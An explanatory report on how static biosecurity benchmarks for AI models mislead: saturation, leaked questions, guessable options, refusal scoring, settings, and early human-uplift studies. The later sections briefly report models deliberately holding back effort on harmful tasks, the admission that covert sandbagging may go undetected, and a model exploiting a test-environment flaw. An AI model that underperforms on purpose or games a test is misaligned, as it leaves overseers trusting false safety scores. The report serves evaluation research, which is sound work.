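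Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate benefit. Using written answers instead of multiple choice did not help either, and that comparison is better balanced, with 28 benchmarks of one kind and 31 of the other. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly built into the index, which gives the same gap more weight when a test has more questions.

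Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel warn that regulators often can't update fixed lists of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. They consider saturation most harmful when a test's validity was already doubtful, because people may then believe that a question about a model's abilities is settled.

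### OpenAI's retirement plans

OpenAI's question sets fit the finding on privacy better than the one on expertise. It is considering retiring two of them, the multiple-choice Gryphon set and TroubleshootingBench, both private and written by specialists. OpenAI had already raised doubts about both sets in July, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and it repeated those doubts in September with GPT-6 Astra. It wrote that the Gryphon set "could be saturated" and that TroubleshootingBench "may be approaching saturation".

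The Gryphon set may have reached its ceiling. Astra scored 90%, or 54 of the 60 questions, with refusals counted as correct, while the experts' pooled answers matched the key on only 48. Astra got less than half of TroubleshootingBench right before any adjustment for refusals, so the complaint about that benchmark makes more sense if saturation means passing the threshold. But the VCT is not on the list, even though Astra cleared its threshold by 25 points, compared with only 12 for TroubleshootingBench.

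If OpenAI drops both sets, it will have two of its four static tests of practical biology left. Astra passed one of these, the VCT, and failed the other, ProtocolQA, by about 14 questions out of 108. Its record would go from three passes and one fail to one pass and one fail, even though the model hadn't changed. A developer that retires tests because models pass them, and keeps the ones they fail, will gradually end up with more reassuring results. This has done no harm so far, since OpenAI still applies its stronger safeguards to Astra. It would matter more if the company later used the remaining tests to argue that a model no longer needed those safeguards.

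Developers also retire tests for reasons other than saturation. In the same card, OpenAI dropped two biological design tests on which Astra did very badly. In one, Astra had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and it scored zero. OpenAI discovered that the name of a setting in the test environment revealed that only one candidate was right, and that some interim versions of the model had detected this. The other test graded DNA designs against a computer model's predictions, so Astra could have scored well just by reproducing that model's mistakes.

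OpenAI did not drop TroubleshootingBench immediately. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a life sciences model, still has sections on TroubleshootingBench, ProtocolQA and virology troubleshooting. The November card for GPT-6.2 Astra adds new material, including Bio-Probe, which Turner (2026) highlights in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Bio-Probe uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support it. This keeps the convenience of the question-answer format, and the questions can be much harder than those about textbook facts. However, 21 results is a very small sample, and OpenAI describes the test as exploratory.

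SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. Scores on another SecureBio test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, had already flattened, at 64.7% for GPT-5.5, 66.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.9% for GPT-6 Astra. These totals alone don't show whether OpenAI's models had stopped improving at this kind of virology or whether the remaining questions were too hard or too flawed to register an improvement.

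### Dating an ability, and writing harder questions

A saturated test can still be useful as a record of when models gained an ability. On the VCT, GPT-4o scored near the median virologist and GPT-5.5 scored above every expert tested, a change that took about two years. Tracking that change requires the old questions, because a new test would start a new record. However, the reliability of the dates depends on how consistently the models were tested, and the dates show when models became good at answering such questions, not when a novice could first have used that ability.

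Another reply is that harder questions restore the lost information. The formula implies that they must, as long as their difficulty matches the ability of current models. SecureBio attempted this with its World Class Biology test, whose 96 questions cover knowledge it expects only a handful of world-class experts to have. Models must write out their answers, which are marked against a rubric. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, GPT-6 Astra 61.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 67.6%. These scores are more spread out than those on the pathogen test and well below the maximum, but with only 96 questions, each has a margin of error of about 10 points.

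SecureBio wrote the World Class Biology test at the limit of human expertise, but GPT-5.5, released in the spring of 2026, beat every specialist in the human baseline except one, who had answered only two questions. Harder questions can again separate one frontier model from another, but they can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones unless they test what makes a weapon hard to make. A question can just as easily be hard because it asks for an obscure fact.

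## Leaked questions and answers that can be guessed

A model can answer a question correctly without the knowledge the question is meant to test. The question and its answer may have been in its training data, which is called contamination, or the model may pick the right option from the wording of the choices. Either way, the score overstates the model's knowledge.

Leaked questions and guessable options can cause false alarms in a hazard test because they raise scores. A low score is still good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. But harmless models cross the threshold sooner, and the test is then no longer useful for ruling out danger. Developers have little reason to inflate these scores on purpose, since a high score may commit them to costly safeguards.

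### How questions reach training data

Developers train language models on web text, which includes public tests, copies of them and pages that discuss them. Many try to remove test questions first, for example by deleting documents that share too many runs of words with a known test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic training text can still point a model to the answer. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on duplicates of some of a test's questions also improves a model's results on the questions that did not leak.

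A model that has seen a test question doesn't necessarily answer it better. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test questions to training data. In one experiment, the researchers distinguished between memorising a question and exploiting it to score higher, and found that exploitation increased with model size and with how often the question appeared.

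A model with web search can also come across test material while taking the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three degrees of this: search results that reveal which test a question comes from, pages that give away some of its context, and pages that state the answer. In the novice uplift study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants also found questions from LAB-Bench and from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They kept LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and asked participants not to look at the answers. A question that a novice can find with an ordinary search could easily end up in training data too.

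Some test writers include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, so that developers can find documents containing it and remove them from training data. The practice caught on with BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4 and two older Claude models could reproduce the BIG-bench string, and that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can too. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary string and uses other methods to keep tests out. A model that can reproduce the string must have trained on a document containing it, but not necessarily on the test itself, because people also put the string in blog posts about AI testing.

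### Measuring leaks

One way to measure how much leaks inflate a score is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and compare the results. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular public set of school mathematics problems. People wrote the 1,205 problems in the new test, GSM1k, without help from language models.

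The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard, so the team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. The team also asked people to pick out the one new problem in a group of five, and they succeeded 22% of the time, where chance would give 20%. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and models more likely to generate the text of GSM8k tended to lose more accuracy. The scores of the leading models of 2024 hardly fell. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% in accuracy but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not merely memorised answers.

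The team suspected that strong models had learned to reason well enough for leaks to make little difference. It is less likely that their developers had been more careful, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of a leak, and its developer probably didn't clean the data for that model alone. Leaked answers could raise scores more on hazard tests, because a model can reason through an unfamiliar arithmetic problem but can't work out an obscure fact about a virus.

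Two years later, contamination is still a problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measured it in four recent open base models (models not yet trained to be assistants). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a question as leaked if it was not in the input but the model went on to write it out in full, with its options and correct answer. The study covers 20 benchmarks, including HumanEval (programming), GSM8k and GPQA (graduate-level science).

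| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8k leaked | GPQA leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, drops from first place to last. It recited one programming problem complete with a typo from the original. The adjusted averages are harsh, because a model could presumably have solved many of the leaked school mathematics problems without having seen them. But the method detects only exact recitation, so a result of 0% doesn't prove that a test stayed out of the training data.

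Researchers usually can't run this check on closed models, which the public can use only as finished assistants. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) instead hid one option of a multiple-choice question and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply it. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong option, so a correct guess suggests that the model memorized the question. All three models guessed right much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives more direct evidence from a coding test. Every frontier model the company checked could reproduce the reference solution or details of the problem text for some tasks.

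### The evidence on hazard tests

These measurements cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge. No known study measures how many questions from WMDP, LAB-Bench or the VCT have leaked into a current model's training data. Contamination in static hazard tests is therefore mostly inferred from how common it is elsewhere. The nearest direct evidence is from an agentic cybersecurity test, in which OpenAI saw GPT-6 Astra use a software flaw it had memorized in training.

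At least one team has deliberately trained a model on hazard questions. To make their copy of gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, Wallace and colleagues trained it on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and LAB-Bench's cloning problems, among other material. They could have learned little about that copy from its score on either set, and they judged it on other tests.

Two comparisons offer weak evidence that leaks are not driving recent scores. SecureBio tested Astra on the original VCT and on a second version, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* dates to July 2026. The model scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the second version. Without contamination, one would expect matching scores if most questions in the second version are new and equally hard, but the match is weaker evidence if many old questions remain. Astra also beat the expert threshold by 12 points on TroubleshootingBench,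 which uses unpublished protocols, but fell about 13 points short of the threshold on ProtocolQA, which uses published ones. Leaks would produce the opposite pattern, although the two tests differ in difficulty and had different experts.

It isn't always clear what should count as a leak in a hazard test. A model trained on a published protocol may be able to identify which step a ProtocolQA question has altered. That training makes the question easier, but it also means the model could explain the protocol to an attacker. Memorised answers to the test questions would also raise the model's score, but they wouldn't help anyone in a laboratory.

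### Public and private sets

The surest defence against leaks is not to publish the questions. OpenAI calls its multiple-choice Gryphon set uncontaminated because the company and its partner wrote it in-house and have never released it. Keeping questions private also lets writers ask about things that would be irresponsible to put online. But it prevents outsiders from checking whether the answer key is right, the questions are relevant to a real attack, or a model could guess the answers.

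Li and colleagues published the WMDP questions, so anyone can examine them, but a model may also train on them. The questions also test knowledge that is a step removed from what would be dangerous.

As a compromise, the GSM1k team kept its problems private but promised to release them by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95% accuracy. It also held back a small reserve of problems, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. A release date makes sense for school mathematics, but a question too sensitive to publish today may still be too sensitive in five years.

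Hazard testers can instead have an outside organisation hold the questions and run them on several companies' models, as SecureBio does with the VCT. This makes the results easier to compare, and developers don't grade their own models. But readers still have to trust the organisation, and they might miss flaws in questions they can't see. Researchers found the most serious known flaw in WMDP because they could analyse its published questions.

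### Choosing an answer without the question

Answer options can help a model guess the correct answer without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models multiple-choice tests of science, general knowledge and common sense with the questions removed, leaving only the four options and a few examples of the format. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, in one case by 33 percentage points.

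The researchers then tested whether memorised answers explained this result. They restored the question but made the options useless by leaving them blank, omitting them, or printing the correct answer four times. A model that remembered the right letter would still have done well, but the models performed at about the level of the simple baseline, so memorisation was probably not the main cause.

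Without the question, some models did better when they saw all the options together than when they judged each one alone, which suggests that they compared the options. If three options are odd numbers and one is even, for instance, the even one stands out. Models could also sometimes reconstruct the missing question. In 43 cases, one model invented a question that the options could answer and then chose the correct option. Of those invented questions, 42% meant the same as the original. Answering correctly without the question can therefore require knowledge of the subject.

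O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a similar check on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they showed three models only the answer options, without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP appeared, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain its score.

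All three models answered 405 of the questions correctly, or 32%. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on about 14%, so they were probably relying on many of the same cues. In one of these questions, about the enzyme that copies an influenza virus's genetic material, the correct option is also the longest and most detailed.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. The difference was large for a model of their own, which had about 7 billion parameters and no special safeguards:

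| WMDP biology questions | Number | Score | Score corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.8% | 37% |
| Guessable without the question | 405 | 73.3% | 64% |
| Robust | 868 | 43.2% | 24% |

The standard correction for guessing removes about a third of this model's apparent knowledge. Some of what it removes may be real knowledge, because a model that knows biology can recognise a true statement without seeing the question, and removing such questions also removes easy ones. But knowledge can't fully explain how models answer the guessable questions. A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on data stripped of text about dual-use biology still scored 49% on them, almost twice the chance level.

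Adding more options doesn't necessarily make answers harder to guess. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick correct answers from the options alone, then tested it on options it had not seen. It scored 39% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten, even though random guessing would score 25% on MMLU and 10% on MMLU-Pro. Corrected for guessing, its score rose from 19% to 34%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and the researchers suspect that options written by language models are easier to tell apart from correct ones.

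This experiment shows that the cues exist, but it doesn't show that models rely on them in an ordinary test. Without the special training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options.

### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues also tested a remedy they call answer matching, in which the model writes an answer without seeing any options and a second model compares it with the correct one. They first tried it on hard mathematics problems, where software can reliably check written answers. For each marking method, they measured how closely its question-by-question results agreed with the software's, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

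| How testers marked the model | Agreement with the true result |
|---|---|
| Likelihood the model gave to each option, without showing it the list | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judged each option separately as right or wrong | 0.43 |
| Written answer, judged by a large model without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Written answer, matched to the correct answer by a very small model | 0.97 |

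Most multiple-choice scoring errors came from crediting the model with problems it could not solve unaided. Judging options one at a time produced nearly the right total, about 50% compared with 52% for answer matching, but often credited the wrong problems.

The team then used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA. People graded 800 written answers from four frontier models on each test, and the best answer-matching models agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models when the answer options were removed, and the best model scored about 60%. A test that looks nearly saturated may therefore still have room for higher scores if models must write their own answers. But Akhtar and colleagues found that written-answer benchmarks were no less saturated, which is a reason to expect that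 room to be temporary.

### Repairs and what they cost

Multiple-response questions, the VCT's format, keep the options but make cues much less useful. Suppose a model that knows no virology can use the wording to judge each statement correctly 65% of the time, with independent errors. It would get about 18% of four-statement questions right, compared with about 6% by tossing a coin for each statement, but only about 1% of ten-statement questions. A computer can still mark the answers at almost no cost. However, the model only has to recognise true statements, whereas someone in a laboratory needs it to come up with the diagnosis. Chandak and colleagues treat such formats as essentially equivalent to judging each option separately, which agreed only moderately with the true results in their mathematics experiment.

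O'Brien and colleagues used another repair that needs no human graders. They showed the model only the question and checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability, adjusting for length. They had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without the list of answers, such as those with an "all of the above" option. This method did worst in the mathematics experiment, although it may suit factual recall better than problems that require working out.

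OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options from the 108 questions in its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which it considers harder and more realistic than the original. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the answers and blocked sites such as protocols.io so that models with a web browser could not look up the correct protocol. Blocking sites does not address protocols that are already in a model's training data.

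TroubleshootingBench addresses that weakness by using protocols that are not available online. Scientists wrote out the protocols and had to change at least several steps in any procedure they took from a publication. Each question introduces a realistic mistake, such as breaking up a tissue sample poorly, and describes how the experiment failed. The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols. After other experts reviewed them, OpenAI kept 52, which yielded 156 questions.

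Such questions take a lot of work to write, and people's time also limits the human baseline. The 12 scientists who provided the baseline answered one question per protocol, or 52 in all, and Wallace and colleagues ran their models on the same 52. If they had scored the models on all 156 questions, two-thirds of the questions would have had no direct human comparison.

When Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing 17 models, marking written answers, which they call answer matching, cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. Finding suitable questions costs more. More than half of the multiple-choice questions they examined were too vague without their options or had several correct answers, so experts would have to rewrite them or list every acceptable reply. The researchers did not test whether a model could fool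 the grader by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

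## Refusals, prompts and settings that change the score

Leaks and guessable options raise scores, while refusals, badly worded prompts and unsuitable settings lower them. In a hazard test, a score that is too low is the more dangerous error because it may lead a developer to leave out necessary safeguards, whereas one that is too high may lead it to add unnecessary ones.

Developers train models to decline questions about dangerous biology, so a raw score on a hazard test depends on both the model's knowledge and how often it refuses to answer.

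### How refusals turn a score into a range

GPT-6 Astra passed the multiple-choice Gryphon set only because OpenAI counted all its refusals and cautious partial answers as correct. The model gave the right answer to 38 of the 60 questions, below the threshold of 48. Counting the refusals and partial answers raised its score to 54.

The two scores differ by 16 questions that Astra declined. It would have needed to get ten of them right to reach the threshold. It was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered, about 86%, so it would probably have passed if it had answered every question, unless the ones it declined were much harder than the rest. Even blind guesses on the 16 would have added about four correct answers and brought the score to 70%.

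The other three tests have similar ranges:

| Test | Refusals marked wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Multiple-choice Gryphon set | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

OpenAI published the scores in the second and fourth columns. The third column follows from them if no refusal earned credit in the raw score.

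The threshold falls inside the range only on the Gryphon set, so the other three verdicts stay the same however OpenAI counts refusals. But the range on TroubleshootingBench is 15 points, which is wider than Astra's 12-point raw margin over the threshold. A model with slightly less knowledge and the same refusal rate could easily have had an ambiguous result there too.

Refusals also make it harder to compare one model with the next. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of its reported scores mostly to safety training, not to greater ability. Greater caution can raise a model's score when refusals count as correct, and lowers it when they count as wrong. If refusals count as correct, a model that refused every question would score 100%. The Gryphon set may also be further from its ceiling than the 90%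 score implies, because Astra never properly answered 16 of the 54 questions credited to it.

The model may be able to do better than the top of the range. OpenAI describes the score with refusals counted as correct as a conservative upper bound on performance, but it also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on potential capabilities. Both can be true because counting refusals as correct gives the model credit for every question it declined, but not for questions it got wrong and might have got right with better prompts or further training.

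### Counting refusals as correct or leaving them out

SecureBio leaves refused questions out and reports the percentage correct among the rest. If *c* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and *r* is the share it refuses, the two corrections are:

- OpenAI's: *c* + *r*
- SecureBio's: *c* / (1 − *r*)

OpenAI's correction assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly, while SecureBio's assumes that it would have done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered. OpenAI's corrected score is therefore higher by the share of questions refused multiplied by the error rate on the answered questions. The gap is largest when a model refuses often and gets many of the other questions wrong.

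A model's score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. SecureBio found that, on the few questions it answered, Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5, which refused almost nothing and scored 64.7%. If Opus 4 had refused 90% of the questions and answered 65% of the rest correctly, it would score 6.5% with refusals marked wrong, 65% with refusals excluded, as SecureBio does, and 96.5% with refusals marked correct, as OpenAI does. The lowest score would make the model look ignorant, and the highest would make it look better than any expert.

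SecureBio's 65% would come from less than a tenth of the test, and Opus 4's refusals determined which questions counted. The score is too high if the model mainly answered tamer questions that were also easier, and too low if it refused the questions it was best able to answer because it recognized where they led. The score alone doesn't show which happened. On its charts, SecureBio fades the point for any model that refuses more than a quarter of a test, and adds a warning sign when refusals exceed 90%.

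Less extreme refusal rates cause the same difficulty. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the pathogen test but outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. If it scored 65% on those, its score on the whole test could have been anywhere from 42% to 77%, so it is unclear which model would score higher if both answered every question. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered.

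The corrections also depend on what counts as a refusal. On some agentic biology tasks, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5's output included a statement that it couldn't help, followed by a partly correct answer. In one task, every run contained such a statement, but the model still earned some marks. SecureBio's correction discards all of those runs, including the ones with useful content.

Some refusals come from separate filters that developers run to block questions or replies, rather than from the model itself. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4's refusals on another SecureBio test included blocks by such filters, so the gap between the two models' refusal rates may partly reflect this difference in filtering.

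### Testing a model that doesn't refuse

A helpful-only model lets testers observe answers that they would otherwise have to estimate. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an agentic test of whether a model can get DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol intended for release refused outright, but the helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", set a new high score.

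Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5 for the VCT and its other automated tests on known biological weapons, because refusals had lowered the ordinary model's results. This was an earlier version than the finished model. Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare them directly.

Removing refusals can change a model in other ways. Specialists who questioned Claude Mythos 5.1 found that it made over-optimistic plans and presented guesses as firm figures. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the ordinary model too, but thought they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version, which the specialists mostly used. If so, tests of the helpful-only version would understate the model's full ability, which they are meant to reveal.

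OpenAI published scores for both versions of GPT-6 Astra on several biological prediction tasks. The helpful-only version did slightly better at predicting how coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) but worse at predicting how mutations alter a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). If the two versions differed only in refusals, the helpful-only version should do worse only through chance variation between runs. OpenAI reported the higher of the two results for the protein task, which is sensible when the aim is to measure the most a model can do.

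Helpful-only models sometimes hesitate or refuse as well. Developers train them not to refuse, but the models can still detect dangerous requests, and the training may not remove every tendency to hold back on them. Anthropic checked for this in a sample of 2,440 test transcripts, including 1,700 from the helpful-only Mythos 5 working on biological tasks. Another Claude model graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or half-hearted effort, and a researcher read the nine that it flagged.

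In six of the nine cases, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to do the task properly. In two, it reasoned that it should not try too hard at the most harmful part of the task. In the ninth, it rejected a programming shortcut as unfair. The eight biological cases make up about 0.5% of the 1,700 transcripts, though a model that grades another model's reasoning may miss some.

Anthropic concluded that the effect on its results was probably small. The hesitation did not appear to lead to refusals or materially worse work, and the model usually pointed out the weaknesses in its answers. Several of the most important tests also involved harmless tasks that gave it no reason to hesitate. That last reason applies less to static hazard tests than to the overall risk assessment, because hazard questions are much more likely to make a model hesitate.

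### Prompts and settings

The wording of a prompt can change the score even when the question stays the same. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused less firmly when its testers phrased requests differently, so two teams could give the same model the same questions with different instructions and record different numbers of refusals.

Anthropic's VCT results show how much settings matter. Newer Claude models can reason before they answer, and an "effort" setting controls how much work they put in. In 2026 Anthropic updated its version of the test to support these settings, and reported the scores of two earlier models under both set-ups:

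| Model | Old set-up | Revised set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by three points under the old set-up and trailed it by four under the revised one. On 322 questions, Opus 5 lost about 13 correct answers and Mythos 5 gained about 10, although neither model had changed. Anthropic considers the two set-ups equivalent and the differences not meaningful for the danger it is judging. That is reasonable, since all four scores are more than twice the virologists' average of 22.1%. But the set-ups give opposite answers about which model is better at virology, and Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 in the revised set-up doesn't show that it is any better or worse than Mythos 5.

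A four-point shift would matter more for a model near a threshold. A model that scored 20% on the VCT under one set-up and 24% under another would be below Anthropic's threshold in the first case and above it in the second.

Software faults can also lower scores without anyone noticing. While preparing its tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic discovered that some of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts to use tools had failed because of errors in the earlier testing. The corrected scores it published differed only slightly. Anthropic found the fault because it was rerunning the tests, and an outsider with only the published percentage could not have found it.

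The software used to run a model is another setting. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's system for running models as agents, and it scored about 68% on World Class Biology either way. In the same report, GPT-5.6 Sol was about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. But a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 53.2% in April. A different version of the model or different software could account for the six-point difference.

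The right setting depends on the purpose of the test. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, a system card for revised versions of GPT-5.6, says the company runs its safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning setting its users get, because that covers the vast majority of use. This makes sense for measuring how a model usually behaves. But a capability test has to account for a determined user, who would choose the most powerful setting available, so a low score at a low setting would be weak evidence about the danger. SecureBio used a very high reasoning setting for its static tests of GPT-5.5.

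### What a low score can still rule out

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or underperform on purpose. Anthropic saw no concerning case of deliberate underperformance by the finished Mythos 5, but OpenAI wrote that it probably could not reliably catch GPT-6 Astra if the model tried this covertly. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2024.

Missing even a modest number of dangerous models can spoil a rule-out test. In the earlier example of 1,000 new models, 98 of the 100 dangerous models passed, so a model that failed had only a 0.3% chance of being dangerous. If refusals, poor settings and deliberate underperformance together reduce the number of dangerous models that pass to 80, then 20 dangerous models fail along with 630 harmless ones, and a model that fails has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. A developer that wants safeguards whenever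 that chance exceeds 2% would then need them even for models that fail.

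## The weak link between test scores and real-world uplift

Even if testers solved all of these problems and a model's VCT score reflected everything it knew about virology, the score would only measure how well the model answers questions that a virologist wrote. Developers want to know what a person, probably not a virologist, could make with the model's help. How well the score predicts this is the main question about the construct validity of hazard tests, and until 2026 there was very little experimental evidence on it.

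### From a correct answer to a harmful act

Several things have to go right between a model's knowledge and any harm, and static questions test few of them:

| Step | What a static question can test |
|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | This step, apart from leaks, guessing and refusals |
| The user gets the answer out of the model | Nothing, because an expert has already written the question |
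| The user accepts good advice and rejects bad advice | Nothing |
| The user carries out the advice by hand | Whether the model can describe a technique |
| The user obtains materials and equipment | Whether the model knows how one might |
| The user keeps going through repeated failures | Whether the model can diagnose one failure from a full description |

Questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) give the test-taker a lot of help by supplying the whole scenario and a list of statements. A novice whose cell culture is dying has to notice which details matter and describe them without such a list.

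Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring three things on the same task: how well people do with ordinary tools such as web search (H), how well the model does alone (AI), and how well people do with the model (HAI). The uplift ratio is then

U = HAI / H

A static test measures only the model's own score, which does not determine uplift, the ratio of people's scores with the model to their scores with only the internet. If a model scores 60% and its users copy out every answer, they also score 60%. Their uplift is 1.2 if they would have scored 50% with only the internet, and 12 if they would have scored 5%. In both cases, the ratio is lower if the users ask poor questions or disbelieve the answers.

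### Planning studies before 2026

The first experiments with people tested planning. In 2023, Soice and colleagues asked small groups of students with no scientific training to plan a biological attack using chatbots, and concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* points out that the study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure uplift.

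In 2024, RAND randomly assigned 45 people, with varying knowledge of biology and of language models, to make plans using either the internet alone or the internet and a model. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar study of GPT-4 that year with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving the full statistics.

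These results come from models that are more than two years old, and the studies were small enough to miss a moderate effect. The studies also went no further than a written plan. OpenAI noted that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat, and that its study did not test whether anyone could physically build one.

Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 also tested planning, with participants working out on paper how to acquire a biological weapon. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's admission that it was "not sure" how uplift in such a trial translates to the real world. The company relied on a probabilistic model to connect the two, and said it had funded longer studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge.

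### Novices at a computer

Two experiments published in 2026 used models from mid-2025. The novice study by Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, took place entirely at a computer. Ten people from backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered the written tests over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the web, so each person served as their own control. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer coding and design problems. Most did one task, either with or without models.

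Participants with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% for those with the internet alone, or roughly three and a half times as high. The headline result is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio and the 4.16 appears to be one too. An odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

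On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which is above the virologists' average. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices if they took longer.

The ratios are large partly because the novices started so low. On the VCT, people with only the web may have done little better than chance. The one set without uplift was a long virology design problem, on which people with models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and suspect that this made the task more about reading than searching for information. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding information. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers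 also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused.

The study also measured how much of the models' ability reached their users:

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

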